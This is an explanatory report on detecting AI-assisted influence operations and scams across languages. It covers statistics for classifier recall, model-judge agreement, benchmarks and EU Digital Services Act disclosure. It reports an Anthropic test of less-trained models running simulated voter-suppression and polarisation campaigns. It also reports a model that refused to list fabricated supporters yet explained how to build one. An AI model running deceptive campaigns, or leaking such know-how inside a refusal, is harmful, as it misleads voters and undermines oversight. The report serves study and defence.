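In 11 of the 13 operations, at least some of the instructions or source texts were in Russian, Chinese or Persian. A foreign operator usually has to tell the model what to write, so an analyst who can read the instructions can infer what the output is about. For example, an analyst who knows Chinese but no Urdu can read the request for comments about Baloch and know roughly what the Urdu comments are meant to say. Translation requests are even more useful because the original appears alongside the translation.

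Scams also leave evidence that can be understood without reading the messages sent to victims. A network probably based in Cambodia posed as a dating agency to defraud young Indonesian men. Its Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers used ChatGPT to translate messages to each other. The network also used ChatGPT to produce daily reports listing each victim and the amount the scammers hoped to take from him, which they called his "kill" value, according to OpenAI.

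Operators also exposed many of the influence operations by using ChatGPT for paperwork. In at least seven of the 13, they used it for work reports, performance reviews or sales pitches. Sneer Review's operators produced a performance review describing how they had set up and run the campaign, including the platforms and timelines. In a further case, described in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), operators prompting in Chinese asked ChatGPT for comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and also had it edit their work reports.

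Operators' reports to a boss or client are good leads but weak evidence of success, because operators have reasons to exaggerate. The user behind the "cyber special operations", whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI found some matching activity online, including a hashtag campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. However, according to the user's own reports, platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days, so OpenAI may have seen only what was left.

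The Takaichi campaign also shows that a refusal may achieve little. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which made clear that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. A test of refusals would count the first exchange as a success, but the second was more valuable to the investigators because it revealed the hashtag and let them find the accounts.

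Once investigators have the generated text, they can search for it on social media without understanding it. Fish Food's main user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different X accounts. One tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57 views, so the size of the account probably mattered more than the quality of the text. The same search would work for tweets in Burmese or Tigrinya if the operators posted them unchanged.

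Reviewers can find some signs of an influence operation without reading the posts. Facebook showed that the administrators of several No Bell pages were in Russia and Ukraine, and that a page called Kenya Watchtower had started out as Farmtown5. In Sneer Review, an account with a Korean name posted in Urdu. A few dozen such accounts under one video would be worth a closer look, though a single one proves nothing, since people choose odd usernames.

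Operators know about some of these traces and try to remove them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the people promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel, prompted in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. That instruction would reveal that they were Russian to anyone who could read the prompts. The institute's website referred to a German government as "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light, which a German or English writer would have translated. A similar slip in an Amharic article might be just as obvious, but only to someone who reads Amharic.

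These clues are weaker when the operators share a language with their audience. Suppose a political party in Ethiopia pays supporters to attack a rival in Tigrinya. They would write their prompts in Tigrinya, request no translations, and report to a boss who reads the language too. High Five comes closest to this among the published cases, but even it used plenty of English. The habits that expose a Russian writing for Kenyans would do little to expose a domestic campaign in a small language. They also don't help if the operators run a downloaded model, as the Chinese user said colleagues did with DeepSeek and Qwen.

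### What silence about a language means

Threat reports describe operations that a company found and decided to publish. Neither Burmese nor Tigrinya appears among the prompts or outputs of these 13 operations, although both languages were central to the hate campaigns on Facebook. The absence could mean that nobody is running operations in these languages on ChatGPT, that OpenAI misses them, or that it finds them but doesn't publish them.

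A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose *n* operations use a language, and the company has a probability *d* of finding and publishing each one, independently of the others. Then:

P(no published cases) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If there are ten Burmese operations and the company has a 50% chance of publishing each, the probability that it publishes none is about 0.1%. Finding no published reports would then be strong evidence that there aren't ten such operations. If the chance is only 5%, the probability that it publishes none is about 60%, so finding no reports would be weak evidence. Outsiders don't know *d* for any language, so they can't tell which case applies.

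A lack of published reports about a language is equally poor evidence that a company neglects it. A company with ten excellent investigators who read Burmese would publish nothing if there were nothing to find, and it might ban an account without writing about it. OpenAI states that its October 2025 study of users linked to the Chinese government is based on a selection of its disruptions and gives only a limited snapshot.

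Investigators' choice of suspects also affects what they find. Eleven of the 13 operations came, or probably came, from China, Russia or Iran. These countries run many influence operations, and Western investigators have years of experience with their methods and languages. A team that begins with known Russian networks will find more Russian operations, including ones aimed at Africa. It is less likely to find a Nigerian politician's paid commenters writing in Hausa. We can't tell from the reports how much of the pattern reflects who runs influence operations and how much reflects where investigators look.

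Even the French and English output for Africa can be explained without assuming that investigators missed material in African languages. National newspapers in Kenya and Ghana publish largely in English, so a Russian operator who wants to plant articles there has little need for Swahili or Twi. The language of planted articles doesn't show how common Swahili is in campaigns that rely on comments, voice messages or local radio.

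### What outsiders found on their own

Outside investigators see the posts but usually not the prompts, yet they have corrected OpenAI on at least one important point. In 2024 the company put Stop News in Category 3, largely because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered Stop News to Category 2.

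Local journalists can also follow a campaign after it leaves ChatGPT. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of the network behind Nine—emdash Line, which posted in English about Vietnam's conduct in the South China Sea and against President Marcos. OpenAI had banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts, but their accounts on X kept posting. Philstar's reporters could find the network partly because it posted in a language they publish in and their readers had reason to care.

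In other cases the two kinds of evidence complement each other. The Chinese user told ChatGPT that colleagues had spread a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian. The Chinese service of Voice of America, a US government-funded broadcaster, had reported those rumours in October 2023 without access to chatbot records. OpenAI could add the operators' account of why they did it.

Outsiders also cover some languages better than others. They depend on local newsrooms, research grants and access to posts, all of which are scarcer for speakers of Tigrinya than for speakers of English or French. But they miss different things than companies do. A reporter in Addis Ababa may recognise a suspicious Tigrinya post at once without knowing that a chatbot wrote it, while a company may have the prompt but be unable to read it. If reporters sent companies the exact text of suspicious posts, the companies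 could search their stored outputs for matches in any language, provided they kept those outputs and answered the reporters.

### Testing whether a model can run a campaign

AI companies also test what their models could do for an influence operation. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic defines two levels of risk. At Tier 1, a model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally need several skilled people. At Tier 2, it can run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

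The test puts the model on several simulated social media platforms, where it can create or acquire accounts, post, and track the results over several weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit how fast the model can post, so it has to adapt. In one scenario, it tries to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups in a country and inflames them with emotional, culturally tailored messages.

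Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. It uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests, because the aim is to measure ability. The median scores at the highest difficulty, out of 32, were:

| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
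| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company calls the result inconclusive for two reasons. The first is that the test appears saturated, meaning the model scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate different levels of ability. The second is that Claude simulated the targets, so the score can't show whether real people would trust the model or keep a belief it planted. The second problem seems more serious, because even a much harder simulation wouldn't solve it.

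Anthropic doesn't state which language the test uses. If the scenarios are in English, scores of 29.5 and 28.5 are weak evidence of what the model could do in Hausa. Running them in Hausa would also take more than translating the instructions, because Claude would play the audience as well as the campaigner. If it wrote stilted Hausa, a reader in Kano would notice, but the simulated users might not. The score might stay high anyway, since opening accounts and tracking metrics require little Hausa. Hausa-speaking judges could score the posts separately to show whether the model's language was good enough to persuade anyone. That score might also be low enough to leave room for measuring progress in later models, which the current test no longer does.

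The fully trained models refused both scenarios, and results were similar in Anthropic's separate election test. The test used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts based on patterns in real use. Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 99.67% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. In longer conversations, where a simulated user kept pushing, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. In one of these conversations, it refused to write a list of fabricated supporters but explained in its refusal how someone could construct one. Anthropic doesn't name the languages in its account of the election test either.

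## How could a lab measure what it misses in a language?

A company can estimate how much harm it misses in Burmese or Hausa by having people who know the language read a random sample of the conversations its classifiers did not flag. Outsiders cannot do this because they don't have those conversations. Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a huge archive for evidence and want to know how many relevant documents the search missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, worked out the statistics for cases like that, and they apply to chatbots with little change.

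### Reading what nobody flagged

Suppose a service handles 200,000 Hausa conversations in a month and its classifiers flag 400. Hausa readers check all 400 and find that 300 are harmful, so precision is 75%. They then read 2,000 of the other 199,600 conversations, chosen at random, and find 4 harmful ones. If the rest of the unflagged conversations are like the sample, then:

missed = 199,600 × 4 / 2,000 ≈ 399

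recall = 300 / (300 + 399) ≈ 43%

This estimate depends on four harmful conversations, and another sample of the same size might easily have contained two or eight. Finding four is reasonably likely if such samples contain anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2 on average, which would mean that the classifiers missed between 109 and 1,022 harmful conversations. The 95% range for recall is therefore roughly 23% to 73%, or about 24% to 69% using the method that Webber recommends. The company has learned that it misses at least a quarter of the harm in Hausa, but not whether it catches more than half.

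Even if the sample contained no harmful conversations, the classifiers could still have missed many. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. In a sample of 2,000, *p* could be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The classifiers could then have missed 299 harmful conversations, and recall could be as low as 50%.

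Larger samples help, but slowly:

| Unflagged conversations read | Harmful ones found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 100% | 50% or higher |
| 2,000 | 4 | 43% | 23% to 73% |
| 12,000 | 24 | 43% | 34% to 54% |
| 18,000 | 0 | 100% | 90% or higher |

Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to read less, since a small sample is less likely to include a document the search missed. In one of the article's scenarios, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it didn't retrieve, so recall is 25%. Someone who reads 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents will estimate recall at 31% on average. About one time in 20, they will find no missed documents and report perfect recall. A company that publishes a recall figure for Hausa should therefore also publish the range and the sample size.

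Readers' mistakes matter more than usual here because harm is so rare. A reader who wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 would add two false finds to the four real ones, and estimated recall would drop from 43% to 33%. A second reader should check every conversation the first marks as harmful, which takes little time because there are few.

The sample will also leave out Hausa conversations that language identification has labelled as English. The company could add conversations labelled as English from accounts that have written in Hausa before.

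Reading the conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. Nearly all of the 2,000 are private and innocent, and in a small language community the reader may even know the writer. Removing names and account details would help. The company should also decide in advance what to do if a reader finds a credible threat, since it could hardly just count the threat and move on.

### Reading more of the suspicious ones

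If the sample is random, readers spend most of their time on harmless conversations about things like recipes and homework. The company can instead sample suspicious conversations at a higher rate, as long as it corrects for that rate when it calculates its estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules.

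At Pinterest, a post's chance of entering the sample rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the site's existing safety models. A small constant gives even the least suspicious posts some chance. Each post is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. Sampling this way raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas.

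In the Hausa example, suppose a translation tool and some account signals pick out 9,600 of the unflagged conversations as suspicious. The readers have time for 2,000:

| Group | Size | Read | Each one read stands for | Harmful ones found | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 9,600 | 480 | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Ordinary | 190,000 | 1,520 | 125 | 1 | 125 |

The total is 425 missed conversations, which gives a recall of about 41%. If the suspicious group holds three-quarters of the missed harm, the margin of error on the number missed is about a third smaller than with a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 4,400 conversations to be as precise.

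The saving depends on the risk score, which may be poor in Hausa for the same reasons that the classifiers are. A poor score makes the result less precise but not wrong on average. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the score in a simulation, the 95% range became 63% wider but the bias stayed below 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. In the same simulated population, raising the score to the fourth power before sampling made the range 2.9 times as wide as using the unmodified score, because a few unlikely finds then counted very heavily. In the example above, the single find in the ordinary group already accounts for 125 of the 425.

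Skipping the ordinary group when time runs short would bias the estimate. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes this problem on a video platform that reviews the highest-scoring videos first, which leaves mostly low-scoring videos without a verdict. Estimating the rate separately for each band of scores removes the bias if the unreviewed videos within each band were left out at random, but it can't help with a band that nobody reviewed.

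### Could a model do the reading?

Pinterest has a language model label its samples, at about 5% of the cost of human review. A company with few Hausa readers would be tempted to do the same. The danger is that when harm is rare, even a few false positives outnumber the real finds. Dobi and colleagues give the relation as:

measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the true share of harmful items, *r* is the model's recall and *f* is its false positive rate. Suppose the model catches 90% of harmful Hausa conversations and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones. Of the 199,600 unflagged conversations, 399 are harmful, but the model would mark about 2,350. Counting all of those as harmful would put the classifiers' recall at 11%, when it is really 43%.

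Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which comes from epidemiology:

p = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

The correction works if the company knows *f* very accurately. When *f* is 1.0%, a company that believes it is 1.1% will estimate recall at 63%, and one that believes it is 0.9% will estimate 33%. Hausa readers would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations to measure *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point, far more than they would need to estimate recall directly.

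A better plan is to have the model screen all 199,600 conversations and have readers check the roughly 2,350 it flags, about 360 of which would be harmful. The readers also check a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the model missed. Nobody needs to know the model's error rates beforehand.

### How well do model judges match human ones?

Government AI institutes have compared a model judge with human readers in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore led the exercise with institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

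The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The institutes used people and software to produce more than 6,000 translations of these prompts in the other languages. They gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in a test that ran up to February 2025. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and human annotators then answered the same questions.

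The judge and the annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was 5% or less in Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay. So the judge was not consistently worse in languages with fewer resources. But the prompts were not the same in every language. The Cantonese set left out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested it.

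The Japanese team published its counts for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, which show what the disagreements consisted of:

| | First model's replies | Second model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable replies that the judge marked unacceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

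The judge never flagged an acceptable reply, but it missed about half of the unacceptable replies from one model and nearly two-thirds of those from the other. Agreement was higher for the second model only because fewer of its replies were unacceptable. Vij and colleagues found that, across languages, disagreements were most often over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often passed these replies because of the warning.

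Some of this disagreement has little to do with the judge's command of the language. One of the models answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English, so the judge was often reading English when it disagreed with the Telugu annotator. The rate of disagreement also depends on the question. In French, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability on 3% of tasks, but about whether the reply was a refusal on about 8% of ordinary prompts. Farsi refusals tend to begin with an explanation, and the judge often missed a Farsi refusal that didn't come at the start of the reply.

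The human verdicts were also imperfect. Most languages had few annotators, and Telugu and Farsi had one each. In the Japanese part, annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have inflated the measured agreement. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with each other on several replies, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

### What agreement can and cannot show

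Because raw agreement is high whenever harm is rare, researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the second model in Japanese, the judge and the annotators agreed on 95.25% of replies, but they would have agreed on about 90.2% by chance because both rarely marked a reply as unacceptable. κ is therefore about 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

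Published results for the same language can differ widely. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with native speakers who followed the same written policy, and found a κ of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi when the choice was between safe and unsafe. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which a judge had very low agreement with people in Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Another study in the review found that models gave inconsistent verdicts across languages, with an average κ of about 0.3.

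The judge's task probably explains part of the difference. According to that review, people and models agreed fairly well when they chose the better of two answers, but less well when they scored a single answer, especially in Bengali and Odia. A company can't assume that a judge suited to one task in Bengali will work for another task. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to validate a judge separately in each language and cultural context before relying on it.

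High agreement on a balanced sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that a judge and human annotators agreed on more than 92% of 1,280 examples, averaged over ten languages. The researchers balanced that sample across languages and types of risk. A judge with an 8% error rate could be good enough to compare two models but useless for finding 4 harmful conversations in 2,000.

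*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 studies of model safety in languages other than English. Of these, 26 used only automated evaluation, 12 combined it with human evaluation, and 4 used only human evaluation.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two Hausa speakers from Kano, Nigeria, might give identical labels to a thousand messages from Niger and miss the same local insult. A company that reports high agreement among its Hausa annotators should therefore also report where they come from.

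### Planting test conversations

A company can have native speakers write harmful test conversations, send them through the live service, and count how many the monitors flag. If the monitors flag 86 of 200, recall on these items is 43%, with an uncertainty range of about 36% to 50%. This estimate is far more precise than one from reading 2,000 random conversations, and it doesn't expose any user's private messages.

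Planted conversations can also show where a failure occurs. For each one, the company can record whether the model refused, whether a classifier flagged it, and whether the reviewer who received it made the right decision. The Frontier Model Forum, whose advice is about tests for weapons and cyberattacks, similarly recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Otherwise a developer can't tell whether the model's training or the classifiers around it failed. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations are tests, or they may take extra care.

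*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a similar "Golden Set" of examples labelled by subject experts. Pinterest uses it to check and compare the people and models that label its posts, and to check that its measurements stay reliable as policies change.

Planted items measure recall only on the kinds of misuse their writers thought of. If the writers produce fifty polite requests for fake bank messages, but real fraudsters use slang and never mention a bank, measured recall will be too high. Building the test from conversations that the classifiers flagged in the past would be even worse, because the classifiers would catch nearly all of them again and recall would look close to perfect.

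The random sample is the best check on a planted test. If the monitors catch 90% of planted items but the sample puts recall between 23% and 73%, the planted items are easier to catch than what users send, and the writers should study the four missed conversations before they write more. Test items also become less useful as they leak into training data or as staff adjust the classifiers to catch them, so the company needs to keep them private and replace them regularly.

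### Translated prompts and flag rates

Many researchers translate one set of prompts into several languages, as in the 79-language comparison and the studies using item response theory. A lower score in one language then can't be due to differences in subject, but it could still be due to faults in the translation.

In the institutes' test, translation turned an English prompt about forging handwriting into a Malay prompt about copying it (*menyalin*), which is a more innocent request. Whether a request is legal can also depend on the country. One prompt involved reproducing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright in Canada ended in 2016, so the Canadian annotator for Cantonese was judging a request that was legal there. Mustafa and Wu recount that when ChatGPT was used to translate SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test set, it refused to translate some unsafe content and altered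 some unsafe answers. SafetyBench switched to Baidu's translator, but still had to drop the category of politically sensitive topics because the correct answers differed between the two languages.

Translated prompts may also be too easy. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.6% and 3.1% of prompts on two simpler Chinese test sets, but to 53% on FLAMES, which Chinese researchers built around Chinese values. The FLAMES prompts are also deliberately adversarial, so culture doesn't explain the whole difference.

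Comparing the share of conversations that classifiers flag in each language takes little work, since the company already has the numbers. But a flag rate depends on how much harm there is, how much of it the classifiers catch and how often their flags are wrong, so two languages with the same flag rate can have different rates of harm. In the example, the classifiers flag 0.2% of Hausa conversations. Suppose they also flag 0.2% of English conversations, with precision and recall both at 90%. Then 0.2% of English conversations are harmful, compared with about 0.35% of Hausa ones.

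Changes over time are more informative. If the Hausa flag rate halves in the week after a new classifier goes live, and nothing else about the traffic has changed, the lab should investigate the drop before the next quarterly sample.

### What existing benchmarks offer

A company might try to avoid this work by using a published benchmark, a standard test set for comparing systems. Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability, on nine qualities, rating each quality from 0 (absent) to 2 (systematic).

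Nine of the 10 ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks do. So researchers know how to collect native text in these languages but have seldom done it for safety. Coverage of dialect and code-switching had the lowest average score of the nine qualities. Eighteen safety benchmarks scored zero for it, and only three got full marks, two of them from Singapore.

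Only one of the benchmarks, S-Eval, had been validated in production, by an industrial partner that used it for automated safety testing. Another 19 had some connection to real use, such as testing commercial moderation tools. The benchmarks most rooted in a local culture tend to be academic projects, so there is very little evidence about how they would work in a company's monitoring system.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found a similar imbalance. About 90% of the datasets they reviewed include at least one of the best-resourced languages, but under 8% include any language from the group with almost no digital text.

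Mustafa and Wu propose six principles for better benchmarks:

- Include a minimum amount of text by native speakers, and disclose how much comes from translation or software.
- Report results for each language as a matter of course.
- Take the categories of harm from people who know the place, or check the categories with them.
- Measure false positives as well as missed harm.
- Treat dialect and mixed languages as a core part of the test, and report them separately.
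- Test under realistic conditions, in which harm is rare and users try to evade detection.

These are sensible, and a company could apply all six to its own planted items. But the review acknowledges that they come from patterns in existing benchmarks, and that nobody has shown that tests built this way lead to better moderation.

The scores also involve a fair amount of judgement. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu independently rescored 12 of them. They agreed exactly 51% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time, for a weighted κ of 0.43, which counts as moderate agreement. For dialect and code-switching, κ was only 0.21. They then checked their disagreements against the original papers, changed 18 of 48 scores, and sharpened the definitions of the qualities they had agreed on least. The finding that 18 benchmarks ignore dialect uses the improved definitions, but no second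 person has rescored the full set, so the exact number might change, though the general picture probably wouldn't.

### What native data costs

Good native data is expensive to collect at scale. *AfriHate*, with about 75,000 items, needed more than 20 institutions and a grant. RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. Even then, quality isn't guaranteed. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the speakers came from Egypt.

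Measuring recall in one language is a much smaller job. If a reader needs one minute per conversation, 2,000 conversations take about 33 hours, which would cost between $630 and $1,800 at the RTP-LX rates. Writing 200 planted conversations at ten minutes each would cost the same. Long conversations, second readers, security checks and support for people who read disturbing material would raise the cost, perhaps severalfold. This would still be a small expense for a large AI company, but it might be too expensive for a university group that wants to cover 50 languages.

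Even a well-funded lab also can't immediately find readers in a language with few trained annotators. Tests on weapons need people who know both the language and the science, and export rules may restrict who can see the prompts. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers of coverage, with full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. It adds that jailbreak tests should cover a broader range of languages, because an attacker can use one that has few ordinary users.

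Defenders of translated tests say they are better than none, which is true for a company with no Hausa test. Software can translate a thousand prompts in an afternoon, and a Hausa speaker can correct the worst errors within days. If a classifier misses standard Hausa, it will almost certainly miss slang too, so a bad result justifies acting at once. Passing the test shows only that the classifier can handle translated text. Critics of translated tests mostly accept a mixture. Mustafa and Wu recommend combining translated and native text and disclosing the proportions, and the Frontier Model Forum warns only against relying on machine translation alone.

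## What must companies disclose about language coverage, and who can check it?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. ChatGPT is now covered by the act too, but as a search engine, and these language rules apply only to platforms. Outsiders who want similar figures for a chatbot, or for a language that isn't official in the EU, such as Hausa, on any service, mostly depend on what companies choose to publish.

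### Moderators by language

A platform counts as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42 of the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires these platforms to report every six months on their moderation staff, including the staff's linguistic expertise.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the format. A moderator counts towards a language if they understand it at level B2, which is upper intermediate on the European scale. Someone at that level can follow a news article but may well miss slang or a veiled threat.

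Platforms count a moderator who knows several languages once under each. Suppose ten people know both German and Dutch but spend 95% of their time on German. The platform reports ten moderators for each language, although Dutch gets the equivalent of half a full-time job. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English but only 4% as working exclusively in it. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do.

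Even so, the counts have revealed some large gaps. In 2023, all 2,294 of X's moderators knew English and 81 knew German, but X had only one speaker each of Dutch, Polish, Croatian and Lithuanian, according to DutchNews.nl's *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). Kroet (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content in the first half of 2024 but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

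*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the number of posts, which is more informative than a headcount alone. According to The Media Leader's report on the study, X had one moderator for about 92,000 Bulgarian posts a day. It had a similar number of moderators for Italian, which had 78 times as many posts, or roughly seven million a day. Relative to the volume of posts, Spanish and Arabic had 7% as many moderators as English. YouTube did much better, with more moderators per post than English for most of the languages it covered.

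*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates what share of hateful tweets the moderators that Twitter (now X) reported having in late 2023 could have reviewed. It assumes that 31% of their work went to hate speech, and its estimates range from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German. The Spanish figure may be too low, because most Spanish speakers live outside the EU and a company's EU report need not include staff who work only on Latin American posts.

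### What the accuracy figures mean

Platforms must also report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, both overall and for each of the 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports in the common format, which cover the second half of 2025:

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
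| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |

Only Facebook and Instagram covered every language. (Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, whose breakdown they also describe as being by country.) Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts, so it used countries instead. In a country like Belgium, good results in French could then mask poor ones in Dutch. Country figures also hide how the software treats Arabic speakers in Germany.

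Facebook's 100% accuracy figure could be correct even if its software missed nearly half of the harmful posts. Suppose users publish a million posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. With 52% recall and 96% precision, the software removes 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly removes about 22 others. It classifies about 999,498 posts correctly, which rounds to 100%.

Recall is the most useful of the three figures, but also the hardest to interpret. The Commission's instructions define all three in terms of "automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the harmful content a company left up, and the instructions don't prescribe how to find it. One company might read a random sample of all posts, while another might check only posts that users reported. The second method misses harmful content that nobody reported, which is likely to be common in a language whose speakers have given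 up on reporting.

YouTube's recall figure of 0.15% is easy to misread without its definition. Taken literally, it means the software caught 15 of every 10,000 harmful items, but YouTube may have compared a narrow group of fully automated removals with all the violations it knew about. YouTube reported ads separately, with recall of 99.96%. These reports don't establish that TikTok's software catches 600 times as much harm as YouTube's.

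The form also has no separate column for sample size or margin of error, so a recall of 90% in Maltese could be based on 20 posts or 20,000.

These figures matter more as software makes more of the decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Outsiders can't work out the missing language figures from the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions either. The eight platforms submitted about 630 million records to it in the second half of 2025, but *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) lists the lack of language-specific data among the database's notable limitations.

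The reporting duty also covers only the EU's official languages. It excludes Arabic and Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak, as well as Hausa, Amharic and Burmese. A platform could comply fully with Article 42 without employing anyone who reads Tigrinya. Companies may report more than the law requires, as X did in 2023 when it gave a number for its Arabic moderators.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

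On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

Search engines have many of the same duties as platforms, including risk assessments, independent audits and access for researchers. But the paragraph of Article 42 about moderators and accuracy by language covers only "very large online platforms", and the European Commission's form marks the corresponding rows the same way. OpenAI therefore seems to have to report an overall accuracy figure but no breakdown by language. However, a Commission overview page lists reporting on moderators' linguistic expertise as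 a duty of search engines too. The text of the law should prevail, though OpenAI's first reports may show how the Commission interprets it.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users of its search function, which is only part of the service (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Whether chat is covered matters for misuse monitoring because someone can ask ChatGPT to write fifty fake bank messages without using search.

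### Auditors, researchers and the Oversight Board

Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, found that 79% of audit opinions in the second year were positive, up from 72% in the first, and 6% were negative. A positive opinion means that the company met its legal duties. Those duties don't include a minimum recall for any language, so an auditor could approve a report showing that a classifier barely works in Estonian.

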